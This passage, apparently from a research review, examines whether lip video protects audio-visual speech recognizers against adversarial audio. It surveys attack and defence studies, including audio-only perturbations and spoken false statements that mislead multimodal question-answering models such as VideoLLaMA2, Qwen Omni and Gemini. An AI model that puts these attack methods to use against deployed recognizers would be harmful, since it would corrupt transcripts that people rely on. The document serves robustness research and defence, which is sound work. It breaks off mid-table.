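Kim, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Attention-Guided Reliability Scaling for Contrastive Decoding in Robust Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, do compare predictions. They run the same recognizer with and without video and use the difference to strengthen the effect of the lips:

log p̂(w) = (1 + γ) log p_AV(w) − γ log p_A(w)

Here p_AV is the prediction from both streams and p_A is the prediction from sound alone. The strength γ is at most 0.3 and changes with each piece of the transcript. It is larger when the recognizer's attention to the sound is above its average so far, when that attention is widely spread, and when the two predictions differ by a moderate amount. Kim and colleagues take concentrated attention as a sign of a clear signal. In noise at −15 dB, their method lowered the WER of Llama-AVSR from 37.2% to 33.7%.

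They didn't test adversarial audio, but the two-word example suggests what might happen. The attacked recognizer favors "bet" over "vet" by 99 to 1 from sound alone, and still by about 98 to 2 with video. Because these predictions nearly agree, the disagreement factor alone cuts the correction to about 7% of its full strength. Even the full correction would raise the probability of "vet" only from 2% to 3%.

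All of this assumes that the attacker makes the sound strongly favor the wrong word. A search for the quietest successful perturbation may stop as soon as the wrong word is slightly ahead, leaving the sound ambiguous. None of these studies measured the entropy of adversarial audio. If lip video can outweigh weak false evidence, the attacker needs stronger false evidence, which generally takes a larger perturbation.

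### How much the lips raise the attacker's cost

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, derive a minimum size for a successful attack on one input when the other is left alone. Their theory uses margins, which measure how strongly each stream favors the right answer over the closest wrong one. For log-linear fusion, the margins can be written as

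m_A = log [p_A(right) / p_A(wrong)] and m_V = log [p_V(right) / p_V(wrong)]

The right word wins as long as λm_A + (1 − λ)m_V is positive. An attacker who controls only the sound has to make this sum negative by lowering m_A. If a perturbation of size 1 can lower m_A by at most τ, a successful perturbation must have a size of at least

[λm_A + (1 − λ)m_V] / (λτ)

Yang, Wei and colleagues measure margins in the network's features and include a constant for any built-in preference between the two answers. In *Multimodal Negative Learning*, Gong, Gao and colleagues (2025) derive a similar minimum for networks that average the scores of separate classifiers, a method closer to log-linear fusion. Their version allows changes to both inputs. Leaving the video unaltered gives the expression above.

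With sound alone, the minimum is m_A / τ. If the margin falls steadily as the perturbation grows, adding the lips multiplies the amplitude the attacker needs by

1 + [(1 − λ) / λ] × (m_V / m_A)

Suppose the clean sound favors the right word by 99 to 1. The table gives the increase in amplitude in decibels for several strengths of lip evidence.

| Lips, right to wrong | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 |
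|---|---|---|---|
| 95 to 5 | 0.6 dB | 4.3 dB | 11.0 dB |
| 70 to 30 | 0.2 dB | 1.5 dB | 4.8 dB |
| 50 to 50 | 0 dB | 0 dB | 0 dB |
| 30 to 70 | −0.2 dB | −1.8 dB | −11.6 dB |

The lip video in the "vet" example offers some protection. With equal weights on sound and video, the attacker needs a perturbation 1.5 dB louder, or about 18% more amplitude. The protection is substantial when the lip evidence is clear and the sound has a low weight. But a low weight on the sound is risky, because the video makes the attack easier when the lip reader is wrong, as the bottom row shows.

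Yang, Wei and colleagues explain why training tends to produce the less favorable parts of this table. When a network prefers one input, as audio-visual recognizers usually prefer sound, the other input's margin stays small. The network also gives its preferred input more weight, so any change to that input has a larger effect.

They tested the theory on Kinetics-Sounds, a collection of video clips that a network has to classify using sound and images. A standard network classified 64.3% correctly. An attack on the images reduced this to 61.6%, while an attack of the same size on the sound reduced it to 11.0%. With the sound removed, the network classified 23.0% correctly, so the attacked sound was worse than no sound. The same was true for eight of the ten training methods they compared.

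This is not speech recognition, and the theory gives only a guaranteed minimum, which a real attacker may have to exceed by a wide margin. The theory also assumes that the network processes each input separately before a final linear step. Yang, Wei and colleagues note that this excludes transformers in which sound and images affect all the features. Many audio-visual speech recognizers work this way, so the table suggests which factors matter but does not predict how any particular recognizer will perform.

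Gong and colleagues also found that a common remedy for a weak input can have a drawback. When they trained the video part of a network to match the predictions of the stronger audio part, the video part began to misclassify some examples that it had previously classified correctly and the audio part had misclassified. Video would be most useful against false sound in those cases.

### How the attacker's choice of words matters

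If the speaker says "pet" and the attacker wants "bet", lip video gives no protection. The words are homophenes, meaning they look the same on the lips, so the lip evidence is 50 to 50 and m_V is zero. The table then shows no gain at any weighting, and a better camera or lip reader can't help. Yu and colleagues give "do" and "to" as another such pair. Homophenes can matter in practice, since "pay Pat" and "pay Matt" look the same on the lips but send money to different people.

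An untargeted search that includes the video will tend to find wrong words that match the lip movements, since those need the smallest perturbation. The video may therefore affect the kind of errors more than their number.

A target phrase whose mouth shapes differ from the speaker's should be harder to impose. If the speaker says "pay Pat" and the attacker wants "call the nurse", the video shows the lips closing twice, but the target has no sound that requires closed lips. A target with many more syllables also conflicts with the timing of the mouth movements. The recognizer that Gurban and Thiran describe requires the audio and video to pass through the same states at the same time, so such a target would score lower at almost every moment. Attention-based decoders can draw on different moments from each stream, so they may accept a badly timed target more easily.

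A longer phrase doesn't help lip video outvote false sound if the attacker can alter every word equally well, because the evidence from both builds up. If the lip video favors the right word by 70 to 30 at each of six independent words, it favors the right phrase by about 161 to 1. But if the false sound favors the wrong word by 99 to 1 each time, it favors the wrong phrase by almost a trillion to 1. Length does make an exact target harder to achieve, since an attacker who succeeds on each word 90% of the time succeeds on all six only 53% of the time.

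Context adds a third source of evidence. In "She took the dog to the vet", suppose the decoder's knowledge of language favors "vet" over "bet" by 20 to 1, and the lip video favors it by 90 to 10. If the sound favors "bet" by 99 to 1, adding only context gives "vet" a probability of 17%, and adding only the lip video gives it 8%. Adding both gives it 65%, so the decoder chooses the right word.

The attacker can make context favor the wrong word by changing the earlier words too. If the transcript already reads "She placed a", context favors "bet", perhaps also by 20 to 1, and the probability of "vet" drops below 1%. An attack that rewrites the sentence can therefore benefit from context, which would work against changing one word in an otherwise correct sentence.

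### Blends that match neither stream

When speech sounds conflict with lip movements, people don't simply choose the more reliable sense, as the McGurk effect shows. Portillo López showed 44 people a clip with the sound "ba" and lips saying "ga". 47.7% reported "da", 31.8% reported the "ba" in the audio, and only 13.6% reported the "ga" on the lips.

Log-linear fusion can produce the same result. Suppose the sound gives probabilities of 70% for "ba", 28% for "da" and 2% for "ga", while the lips give 2%, 28% and 70%. Multiplying and normalizing these gives "da" a final probability of 74%, although neither stream ranks it first. So lip video could stop an attacker's word but produce a different wrong word.

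AV-HuBERT was also confident in its blends. In the conflicting clips, Portillo López found that the model gave "da" an average probability of 82% and "ga" 8%. A method that looks for conflict by measuring uncertainty in the final prediction would therefore miss many of these cases.

### Whether a decoder could learn to overrule the sound

Current decoders are more flexible than log-linear fusion. *Large-vocabulary Audio-visual Speech Recognition in Noisy Environments* (Yu, Zeiler and Kolossa, 2021) replaced the weighted sum with a network that takes the reliability measures and every stream's probabilities as input. On average, the network did better than log-linear fusion with the best possible weights, which had to be found using the correct transcript. Such a network could in principle learn to ignore the sound whenever it strongly contradicts the lips.

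Whether a model learns to follow correct lip video over wrong sound depends on its training data. Suppose confident sound indicates the right word 99% of the time, lip video does so 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. With two candidate words, only the sound is right in 29.7% of cases, and only the video is right in 0.7%. Following the sound is therefore correct in about 98% of disagreements.

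The same calculation gave the attacked "vet" a probability of 2%. The recognizer combines the evidence correctly for the speech it was trained on, but under attack, the sounds it is confident about are wrong far more often than in training. Following the lips would be better only if more than 30% of those sounds were wrong.

Ordinary noise training includes few examples like that, because the right words are still in the audio even when another speaker is talking. AV-HuBERT does encounter direct contradictions during pre-training. Grasse and Tata explain that its designers replace some stretches of lip video with stretches from other clips. The lips are wrong in those examples, so the network may learn to favor the sound over the lips when the two conflict. Under attack, it would need to favor the lips.

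A white-box attacker, who can optimize the audio with the real lip video in place, can also adapt to a veto. Suppose the decoder ignores the sound when it contradicts the lips by more than 95 to 5. The attacker can then aim for 90 to 10. If the lips favor the correct word by 70 to 30 and both streams count in full, the attacker's word, "bet", still wins with a probability of 79%. To prevent this, the decoder would have to ignore any contradicting sound stronger than 70 to 30, and the sound could then never correct the lip reader.

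Evidence from other tasks suggests that training on attacks can help. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) studied networks with three inputs for recognizing actions, detecting objects and judging sentiment in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*. An attack on any one input could outweigh the two correct ones. They added a network that estimates which input, if any, is inconsistent with the others, and a fusion step that gives more weight to combinations of inputs that exclude it. They trained both on attacks computed against the full defended system.

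The method improved accuracy under attack by 7.8% to 25.2% over earlier defences in action recognition, without reducing accuracy on clean data. The attackers knew about the defence and could optimize against it, so a veto can work even against an informed attacker. However, the main attacks on images and sound used only ten search steps, and a longer search might have done more damage.

Audio-visual speech recognition has only two inputs, sound and lip video, so a contradiction between them shows that one is wrong but not which. A third input could reveal the wrong one by agreeing with the other. A designer who is sure that nobody can alter the video could make the recognizer use the lip reading in every strong conflict. But even Auto-AVSR gets about one word in five wrong from the lips on TED talks, so some of those conflicts would come from lip-reading errors on clean speech.

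## What attacks on audio-visual systems have shown

Based on the arguments so far, it seems that lip video forces an attacker to use a somewhat louder perturbation but doesn't stop the attack. One well-designed experiment could check this, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published it. The best-documented attack on audio-visual speech recognizers altered the lip video as well as the audio, and the attacks that altered only the audio targeted systems built for other tasks.

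### The comparison that would answer the question

The experiment needs two recognizers that differ only in whether they receive lip video. Call the audio-only one f_A and the audio-visual one f_AV. For each utterance and each budget ε, the experimenter runs two separate white-box searches:

δ_A maximizes ℓ(f_A(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

δ_AV maximizes ℓ(f_AV(x + δ, v), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The second search uses the unaltered lip video v. The experimenter then compares the word error rate of the audio-only model f_A on x + δ_A with that of the audio-visual model f_AV on x + δ_AV and v. The difference measures how much protection the video gives at that perturbation budget.

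Attacks should be tested over a range of SNRs, because a single strong attack may ruin both the audio-only and audio-visual transcripts, and a single weak one may harm neither. The resulting WER curves would also give the gain from video in decibels, and the visual-only WER should appear beside them.

The experiment also needs to include ordinary noise, to show how much of lip video's benefit in noise carries over to attacks. A fair way to compare the two is to choose noise and attacks that raise the audio-only WER equally. Suppose babble and adversarial audio each raise it to 50%. If adding lip video lowers the WER to 20% in babble but only to 42.5% under attack, it removes 60% of the errors in babble and 15% under attack, so a quarter of the benefit carries over.

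### Why replayed audio is a weaker test

A cheaper experiment would compute δ_A once and play the same altered recording to both recognizers. But the damage this does to the audio-visual recognizer can never exceed the damage from a perturbation made for it:

ℓ(f_AV(x + δ_A, v), y) ≤ max over δ of ℓ(f_AV(x + δ, v), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Suppose an attack optimized against an audio-only recognizer raises its word error rate (WER) to 80%, while the same recording gives an audio-visual recognizer a WER of only 25%. That 55-point difference overstates the protection from lip video if a new attack, optimized against the audio-visual recognizer, raises its WER to 70%, because the protection is then at most 10 points.

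As a control, the experimenter can replay the recording to a second audio-only recognizer, trained the same way from a different random initialization. If its WER is also about 25%, the lip video contributed little to the drop.

*Push-Pull* shows that adversarial perturbations can transfer poorly even between similar models. It tested attacks on TalkNet, a network that detects whether the person in view is speaking. A white-box attack on both sound and video reduced TalkNet's mean average precision from 100%, which means that it ranked every speaking clip above every non-speaking one, to 65.2%. The same attack had almost no effect on TalkNet when it was computed on a version without attention between the audio and video streams, or on one with a different kind of audio features. A test that only replayed perturbations from these other versions would therefore have missed TalkNet's vulnerability.

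Replay does measure something real, namely the risk from an attacker who can't get at the model and has to work with a substitute.

### When a failed search looks like robustness

Running a separate search against each recognizer may still give an unfair comparison, because a search may miss the most harmful perturbation. *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, by Tian and Xu (2021), gives a clear example. Their network recognized musical instruments from sound and images, with 88.46% accuracy on the MIT-MUSIC collection. They attacked only the sound, in three ways.

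The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and moves every sample by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss. The network's accuracy under this attack was 50.00%. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Accuracy was 13.46% under PGD with ten steps, and 6.73% under a third method that also takes ten steps but carries some momentum from one to the next. Testing only the first attack would have suggested that the network kept more than half its accuracy.

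The damage an attack does also depends on the attacker's choice of loss. TalkNet has one output that it uses in practice and two that help only in training. In *Push-Pull*, attacks aimed at all three outputs did more damage than attacks aimed only at the one in use. This suggests that the narrower attacks did not find the most damaging perturbations.

A matched comparison that gives both attacks the same number of steps could make the audio-visual recognizer look more robust than it is. Adding video makes the network larger and may make its loss harder to maximize, so the search may stop further from the worst case than it does for the audio-only recognizer. It's fairer to run both searches from several starting points until further steps no longer strengthen the attack, even if one takes much longer. As a minimum check, the attack should cause more errors than random noise of the same power.

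A network can also look robust because it ignores the sound. Tian and Xu trained one version of their network with an existing defence, and it kept 81.73% accuracy under the one-step attack, exactly the same as a network given only images. The defended network apparently relied on the images, and its accuracy without an attack was about five points below the undefended network's. A speech recogniser with the same problem would in effect be reading lips, and would gain almost nothing from clean sound.

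### Attacks on both the sound and the lips

In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, Ma, Petridis and Pantic (2019) attacked two early audio-visual recognizers. One identified single words in LRW, a collection of short clips from BBC programmes. An attack that took repeated gradient steps reduced its accuracy from 97.2% to about 0%.

The other recognizer transcribed the six-word commands in GRID. The attack on it was targeted and counted as a success only when the output matched the attacker's sentence exactly. Ma and colleagues tried three limits on the change to the audio and two on the change to the video.

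| Audio budget | Success with the larger video budget | Success with the smaller video budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 77% | 66% |
| 512 | 36% | 19% |
| 256 | 8% | 2% |

The audio budgets presumably limit how much any one sample can change on the usual 16-bit scale, which runs to 32,767. If so, a budget of 1,024 is about 3% of the maximum, and each halving lowers the limit by 6 dB.

The attacker succeeded less often with less freedom to alter the video, especially when the audio budget was also small. The smaller video budget reduced the attacker's successes by about a seventh at an audio budget of 1,024 and by three quarters at 256. Linear interpolation between the rows suggests that the attacker needed roughly 2 to 4 dB more sound to make up for the smaller video budget.

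This may mean that it is harder to make the recognizer output a false sentence when the lips stay closer to their true appearance. The experiment did not test untouched lips, since even the smaller budget let the attacker change the video, and extrapolating from two budgets to zero would be guesswork. It also did not isolate the benefit of having video at all, which would require running the same attack on an audio-only recognizer.

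The low success rates may also leave out badly wrong transcripts, because only exact matches counted. The LRW result, where any wrong word counted, is a better guide to how much damage the attacks could do, although it too came from altering both streams.

Ma and colleagues mainly wanted to detect attacks. They scored how well the sound and lips were synchronized, expecting a lower score when either had been altered. *DARE* (Mishra, Gupta and Gupta, 2021) presented another attack designed to deceive audio-visual speech recognition.

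Research on the robustness of these recognizers has since concentrated on problems that happen by accident. Kim describes work on background noise, objects that cover the mouth, sound and video that are out of sync, and missing video. No audio-only attack on an audio-visual speech recognizer seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, so the closest evidence comes by analogy from systems that use sound and video for other tasks.

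### When only the sound of an event is false

Tian and Xu came closest to the matched comparison, but their networks recognized events rather than speech. Each network received six seconds of sound, one video frame, or both. They attacked the sound of the audio-only and audio-visual networks separately, with the same budget, and left the image unchanged. They used the datasets MIT-MUSIC (11 instruments), Kinetics-Sounds (27 human actions), and AVE (28 kinds of event). The table gives accuracy. The ten-step attack is the one with momentum.

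| Collection | Image alone | Both, no attack | Sound alone, one-step attack | Both, one-step attack | Sound alone, ten-step attack | Both, ten-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-MUSIC | 81.7% | 88.5% | 0.0% | 51.9% | 0.0% | 20.2% |
| Kinetics-Sounds | 66.1% | 72.4% | 1.9% | 36.4% | 0.1% | 11.2% |
| AVE | 65.2% | 70.4% | 1.2% | 40.6% | 0.0% | 15.2% |

(The ten-step result for MIT-MUSIC is higher than the 6.73% given earlier because it comes from a separate set of tests.)

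On all three datasets, the network with both inputs did better under attack than the audio-only network but much worse than the image-only network. The image therefore gave some protection, but the adversarial audio removed most of the benefit it could have provided.

Adding the image helped less as the attack grew stronger. On MIT-MUSIC, it removed 71% of the audio-only network's errors without an attack, 52% under the one-step attack, and 20% under the ten-step attack. More steps might have reduced this further. These results can't be converted into decibels of protection, because the attacks left the audio-only network's accuracy at or near zero, and a much quieter perturbation might have done the same.

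Accuracy under attack also depended on how the network combined its inputs. Tian and Xu compared five methods on MIT-MUSIC under the one-step attack. A network that placed the sound and image features side by side before its last layer kept 51.9% accuracy, while one that added them together kept 35.6%, although the two were equally accurate without an attack. A method that used the sound to rescale the image features kept only 28.9%. Tian and Xu suggest that more interaction between the inputs may weaken a network. If so, speech recognizers could be more vulnerable, because sound and lip features interact through many of their layers. But the evidence is limited, since the attack took only one step and the test set had only 104 videos.

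There is reason to expect less protection in speech recognition, where lip video is much less informative than sound. On all three of these collections, the image alone was far more informative than the sound alone, and false sound still overrode it.

### When only the voice of a speaker is false

The speaker-detection experiment in *Push-Pull* suggests the opposite. Attacking the sound alone reduced TalkNet's score only from 100% to 99%, while attacking the video alone reduced it to 77% and attacking both reduced it to 65.2%.

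With the same audio budget, the attack therefore lowered the score by one point when the video was intact, and by about twelve points more when the attacker could also alter the video. A correct view of the face seems to have protected the model. TalkNet's task is also closer to lip reading than event recognition is, because the model has to match a face's movements to a voice moment by moment.

However, *Push-Pull* limited the audio perturbation to only 0.0005, compared with 0.06 for Tian and Xu in the table above. Tian and Xu's limit was about 42 dB louder if both groups measured the waveform on the same scale, which is likely but not certain. *Push-Pull* also didn't test a detector that uses sound alone, so its results don't show whether such a small perturbation would have fooled one.

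The task also favors the video, because a viewer with the sound off can often see whether somebody is talking, though chewing or grinning may mislead. Hardly any viewer could write down the words. Cappellazzo and colleagues found that recognizers get nearly all their accuracy from the sound when speech is clean, so a result from a task that relies mostly on the face may not apply to speech recognition.

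### One perturbation for many videos

Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *SoundBreak*, attacked large models that answer written questions about videos with sound. They altered only the sound and reached success rates of up to 96% across four models, counting an attack as successful if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The attacks still worked under simulated room echoes.

Hussain and colleagues optimized a single perturbation over a training set and added it to every video, which is usually harder than attacking each recording with its own perturbation. They tried six optimization objectives. An earlier version of the paper, from January 2026, gives detailed results for the model VideoLLaMA2 on AVQA, a multiple-choice test. The last column is a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) that ignores changes in overall volume.

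| Aim of the search | Attack success | SNR of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Make the right answer less likely | 10.3% | −11.5 dB |
| Reduce attention to the video | 18.7% | −1.0 dB |
| Increase attention to the sound | 56.2% | 0.3 dB |
| Change the audio features | 89.1% | −1.8 dB |
| All six aims together | 96.0% | −6.2 dB |

None of these perturbations was quiet. The most successful had about four times the power of the original sound, unlike the very quiet ones used in attacks on speech recognizers. But loudness doesn't explain the success rates, because the loudest perturbation in the table did the least harm.

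The loudest perturbation came from the attack with the most obvious aim, lowering the probability of the right answer. The model resisted this attack nine times out of ten, so testing only this attack would have made the model look robust, but it failed almost every time under an attack with a different aim. Longer searches also made attacks more successful. When the aim was still to lower the probability of the right answer, attacks that ran for many iterations on a few thousand training examples succeeded more than 80% of the time, while shorter runs on tens of thousands stayed below 20%.

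The third row shows that an attacker can shape a sound to increase the model's attention to it, and that this alone made more than half of the correct answers wrong. Audio-visual speech recognizers that use attention to balance sound and video may have a similar weakness.

Under the combined attack, accuracy on AVQA fell from 95.6% to 3.9%. Random guessing on a multiple-choice test would score higher, so the perturbation did more than hide useful sound. Hussain and colleagues report that the model's average confidence fell only from 0.93 to 0.85. This supports the worry that a recognizer can't detect adversarial audio by checking for uncertainty, at least in its final output.

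Hussain and colleagues conclude that their attacks transfer poorly between models. A perturbation made for VideoLLaMA2 succeeded 10.3% of the time on that model, but only 4.6% on Qwen 2.5 Omni and 3.6% on Qwen 3 Omni. However, these figures come from the weakest attack objective, and a perturbation made for Qwen 2.5 Omni succeeded only 5.1% of the time on that model, barely more often than the one made for VideoLLaMA2.

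The features that the models extract from sound provide better support. The perturbation aimed at VideoLLaMA2's audio features reduced the similarity between that model's clean and attacked features to 0.50, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The same sound disturbed the two Qwen models' features less, with similarities of 0.75 and 0.70.

The same caution applies to a test on Whisper. Hussain and colleagues found that its errors depended mainly on how much a perturbation distorted the sound, and concluded that speech recognizers respond more to general corruption than to adversarial structure. But the attacks had aims, such as reducing attention to the video, that make sense only for a model that takes video, so the perturbations were apparently made for VideoLLaMA2 and then replayed to Whisper. If so, they would affect Whisper much as noise does, because their fine structure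 was not designed for it. When attackers optimize against Whisper directly, as Olivier and Raj did, perturbations at 40 dB are enough to cause errors.

### Misleading speech that people can hear

Some attacks require no optimization. Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, added a synthetic voice to videos and left the images unchanged. The voice repeated a false statement throughout the clip, such as "This is an object of" followed by the wrong label, and was easily audible by default.

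They tested question-answering models on MMA-Bench, which separates questions about a video's images from questions about its sound, and on WorldSense, which mixes the two. On WorldSense, the added voice said a wrong option was the answer. The table shows accuracy with and without the voice.

| Model | MMA-Bench, visual questions | MMA-Bench, audio questions | WorldSense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.7% → 63.8% | 46.6% → 34.5% | 48.7% → 24.1% |
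| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.3% → 96.5% | 95.0% → 84.3% | 69.3% → 37.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 97.1% → 97.0% | 95.0% → 92.7% | 67.1% → 51.7% |

False speech can override correct visual evidence, as it did for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on questions that the images alone could answer. But the two Gemini models lost less than one point on visual questions, so a capable model can still answer from the images when the audio contains a clear false statement.

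The same two models did much worse on WorldSense. The wording may be part of the reason, since "The answer is" sounds like a hint from somebody who knows. The kind of question probably matters too. A visual question indicates which stream to rely on, but a speech recognizer never gets that cue. It always transcribes speech, for which sound is normally the best evidence.

Chen and Ghadiyaram also measured how easily viewers noticed the added voice. When it was too quiet for most people to notice, the share of WorldSense questions on which Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave the attacker's answer rose from 18.3% to 25.1%. At the default volume, the share rose from 17.7% to 60.6%. Ordinary speech loses most of its effect when it is hard to hear. An optimized perturbation can be much quieter because it doesn't have to sound like speech.

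### How lip reading differs from these tasks

A picture of a guitar helps identify the same sound throughout a clip, while lip movements are synchronized with the voice and help identify a different sound at each moment. This could make lip video a better check on false audio, because a wrong word has to match the mouth shapes at the right time. But it also leaves less visual evidence for each decision. A network can recognize a guitar from any clear frame, whereas a speech recognizer may have only a fifth of a second of video to tell "vet" from "bet".

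Recent work on doctored videos suggests that the moment-by-moment match between speech and mouth movements can help reveal manipulation. *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization* (2026) describes a detector that compares the two frame by frame. It correctly classified 95.8% of 1,600 videos from the SyncSpeech collection (95% confidence interval 94.7% to 96.7%). Models that used the lip region did better than models that used the whole face, and frame-by-frame comparison did better than comparing whole sentences. The tests did not include noisy or compressed sound.

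That detector looks for speech whose content has changed, so that a listener would hear one thing and see another. In adversarial audio, a listener still hears the speaker's own words, in time with the lips. The conflict may arise only inside the recognizer, when its audio features begin to resemble those of a wrong word. A separate detector with its own audio features might therefore detect no mismatch. The fused decoder does receive the distorted features, but it has learned to transcribe speech, not to check whether the audio and video agree.

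## Training and decoding that could extend the benefit

Engineers could train a fused decoder to check the audio against the lip movements, or change how the system turns the audio and video into one transcript. Researchers have tried several methods that might help, but only on other tasks, against ordinary noise, or on speech recognizers without video.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training puts attacked examples into the training data. For a recognizer with parameters θ, and with separate budgets for sound and video, the goal is

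min over θ of the average of [ max over δ_a and δ_v of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ_a, v + δ_v), y) ], with ‖δ_a‖ ≤ ε_a and ‖δ_v‖ ≤ ε_v

The inner maximum is the attacker's search, repeated as the recognizer changes. The outer minimum trains the recognizer on whatever the search finds. Setting ε_v to zero would leave the lip video unchanged, so the recognizer would see many examples that ordinary noise training almost never includes, in which the audio strongly indicates the wrong words but the lip movements are correct.

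Each step of the method's search takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training, so a ten-step search makes training take roughly eleven times as long. Olivier and Raj (2021) add in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* that strong attacks take much longer to compute for speech recognizers than for classifiers.

Computing fewer perturbations is one way to save time. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, cut each video into segments, compute a perturbation from a sample of each segment's frames, and apply it to the whole segment. They also vary the difficulty in cycles. Each cycle starts with weak attacks and gradually adds search steps, hides more of the input, and switches off more of the layer that fuses sound and images.

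Zhang, Liang and colleagues tested eight networks on Kinetics-Sounds, using a white-box attack on both streams. Defences based on adversarial training did about 11 percentage points better than the others, and their own version beat the runner-up by 2.28 points. One of the weaker defences, a way of mixing training examples, came from *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-scale Audio Visual Learning* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2022), which found that models with two inputs are not necessarily more robust than models with one. Zhang, Liang and colleagues report their gains as margins over other methods and don't say how much the training lowered clean accuracy.

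Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, do report clean accuracy. Their method, VARMAT, measures how steeply the loss rises when the features of each input change, and adds a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = β × Σ ‖∇ℓ with respect to the features of input m‖, summed over all inputs m

The penalty presses hardest on the input that an attacker could exploit most easily. In a speech recognizer that would probably be the sound.

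The table shows results for one of the four kinds of fast adversarial training they combined with VARMAT. In each cell, the first figure is accuracy without an attack. The second is the share of examples the network classified correctly both without an attack and under a strong ten-step attack on all inputs.

| Collection | Inputs | No defence | Adversarial training | With VARMAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
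| CMU-MOSEI (sentiment) | Video, sound, text | 77.9% / 0.0% | 79.1% / 63.8% | 78.1% / 68.6% |
| UR-FUNNY (humour) | Video, sound, text | 64.6% / 5.2% | 64.3% / 49.4% | 62.8% / 57.2% |
| AVMNIST (digits) | Image, sound | 69.0% / 0.1% | 67.7% / 0.4% | 62.2% / 11.1% |

AVMNIST is the closest of the three to audio-visual speech recognition, because it has only images and sound, and it has the worst result. A network that always named the same digit would get about 10% right, so 11.1% shows almost no protection, and clean accuracy fell by almost seven points. The UR-FUNNY figures need the same caution, since a joke detector that always gives the same answer is right about half the time.

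These attacks also changed the features directly instead of the recording, and a system with robust features can still be vulnerable to attacks on its inputs. On CMU-MOSEI, all four VARMAT networks stayed above 74% when Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attacked the features, but scored between 9.6% and 53.7% when they attacked the inputs with half the relative budget.

Active speaker detection is closer to lip reading. In *Push-Pull*, adversarial training lowered TalkNet's mean average precision on clean video only from 92.6% to 92.2%, and raised it from 49.5% to 62.7% under an attack on both streams. Two extra training goals helped much more. One pushed the average features of speaking and silent frames apart, and the other pulled the sound and face features of each frame together. With both, TalkNet scored 93.9% under the same attack, and combining them with adversarial training raised this to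 99.99%.

A score that close to perfect is suspicious. Other pairs of training goals gave erratic results, and one pair left TalkNet slightly worse under attack than with no defence, although each goal had helped when used alone. In some of these networks, training may have made damaging perturbations harder for the attack to find without removing them. A longer attack, designed around the new training goals, could show whether this happened.

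### Finding the stream that disagrees

The defence against a single false input by Yang, Lin and colleagues, mentioned earlier, rests on a training task called "odd-one-out" learning. The method starts from a finished network with k inputs and freezes the parts that extract features from each. A small added network compares the features and gives k + 1 probabilities: o₁ to o_k that a particular input is false, and o_(k+1) that none is. There are also k + 1 small fusion networks. The first k each ignore one input, and the last uses everything. The system weights their outputs by the probabilities:

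fused features = o₁e₁ + o₂e₂ + … + o_(k+1)e_(k+1)

Here e_i is the output of the fusion network that does not receive input i. If the comparison network puts the probability that the sound is false at 90%, then 90% of the result comes from the fusion network that does not receive the sound.

During training, the computer attacks each input in turn. The comparison network learns to identify the attacked input, and the fusion networks learn to give the right answer despite the attack. Because the feature extractors stay frozen, this can take much less computation than full adversarial training. In one of the three test systems, only about 3% of the parameters needed training.

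A standard network that recognized kitchen activities from images, motion and sound fell from 30.2% accuracy to 0.0% when the sound was attacked. A defended network scored 31.4% without an attack and 22.1% with one. A network trained without sound scored 25.6%, so the defence recovered most of the accuracy possible from images and motion alone.

The comparison network was less reliable than these results suggest. It detected attacked sound 84.7% of the time, but correctly identified only 66.8% of clean clips. In a car's object detector, where a camera and two depth maps show the same scene, the corresponding rates were all above 93%. Yang, Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to how much information the inputs share, because inputs that share more are easier to check against each other. Sound and lip video share only some information, because much of speech isn't visible on the lips.

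False alarms would be costly in speech recognition. On TED talks, Auto-AVSR has a WER of 0.9% with clean sound and video and 19.1% from the lips alone. If a detector wrongly discarded the sound in one clean clip out of twenty, the average WER would be

0.95 × 0.9% + 0.05 × 19.1% = 1.8%

which is twice the normal rate. In the kitchen task false alarms did little harm, because two useful inputs remained whichever one the system ignored.

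Yang, Lin and colleagues limit their claims to systems with at least three inputs. If a system has only sound and lip video, a disagreement between them doesn't show which one is false. The comparison network might still learn to recognize the traces an attack leaves in the sound features, since the training examples are labelled. But that would be ordinary attack detection, and a white-box attacker could search for perturbations that leave no such traces.

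Instead of trusting the lips whenever audio and video conflict, a system could use a third source. A second microphone would help against an attacker who alters one digital recording, but not against one who plays a perturbation into the room. A language model's prediction of the next word could also help, as long as the attacker hasn't already corrupted the earlier words. Nobody appears to have tested any of these arrangements on speech under attack.

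### Keeping a separate lip-reading transcript

Fusion mixes the lip features with whatever the attacker has put into the sound. A system can avoid this by transcribing the two streams separately and combining only the text. Kim, Jang and colleagues built such a system, DualHyp, in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2025), which is also a chapter of Kim's dissertation. Whisper produces its five best transcripts from the sound, and BRAVEn, a lip-reading model, produces five from the video. A small language model, fine-tuned for the task, generates the final transcript from all ten.

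In one example, loud noise caused Whisper to produce guesses such as "thank you" and "the president". The lip reader's best guess was "project management is really my special considering". The language model used these guesses to produce the correct transcript, "project management is really my specialist area", although none of the ten guesses contained "area".

Kim, Jang and colleagues also tested a version that took the second set of transcripts from Auto-AVSR, a fused recognizer, instead of from the lip reader. The comparison used LRS2 with noise between −10 and 10 dB and an object covering the mouth for half of each clip.

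| Transcripts given to the language model | Babble | Competing speech | Music | Natural sounds | Overall |
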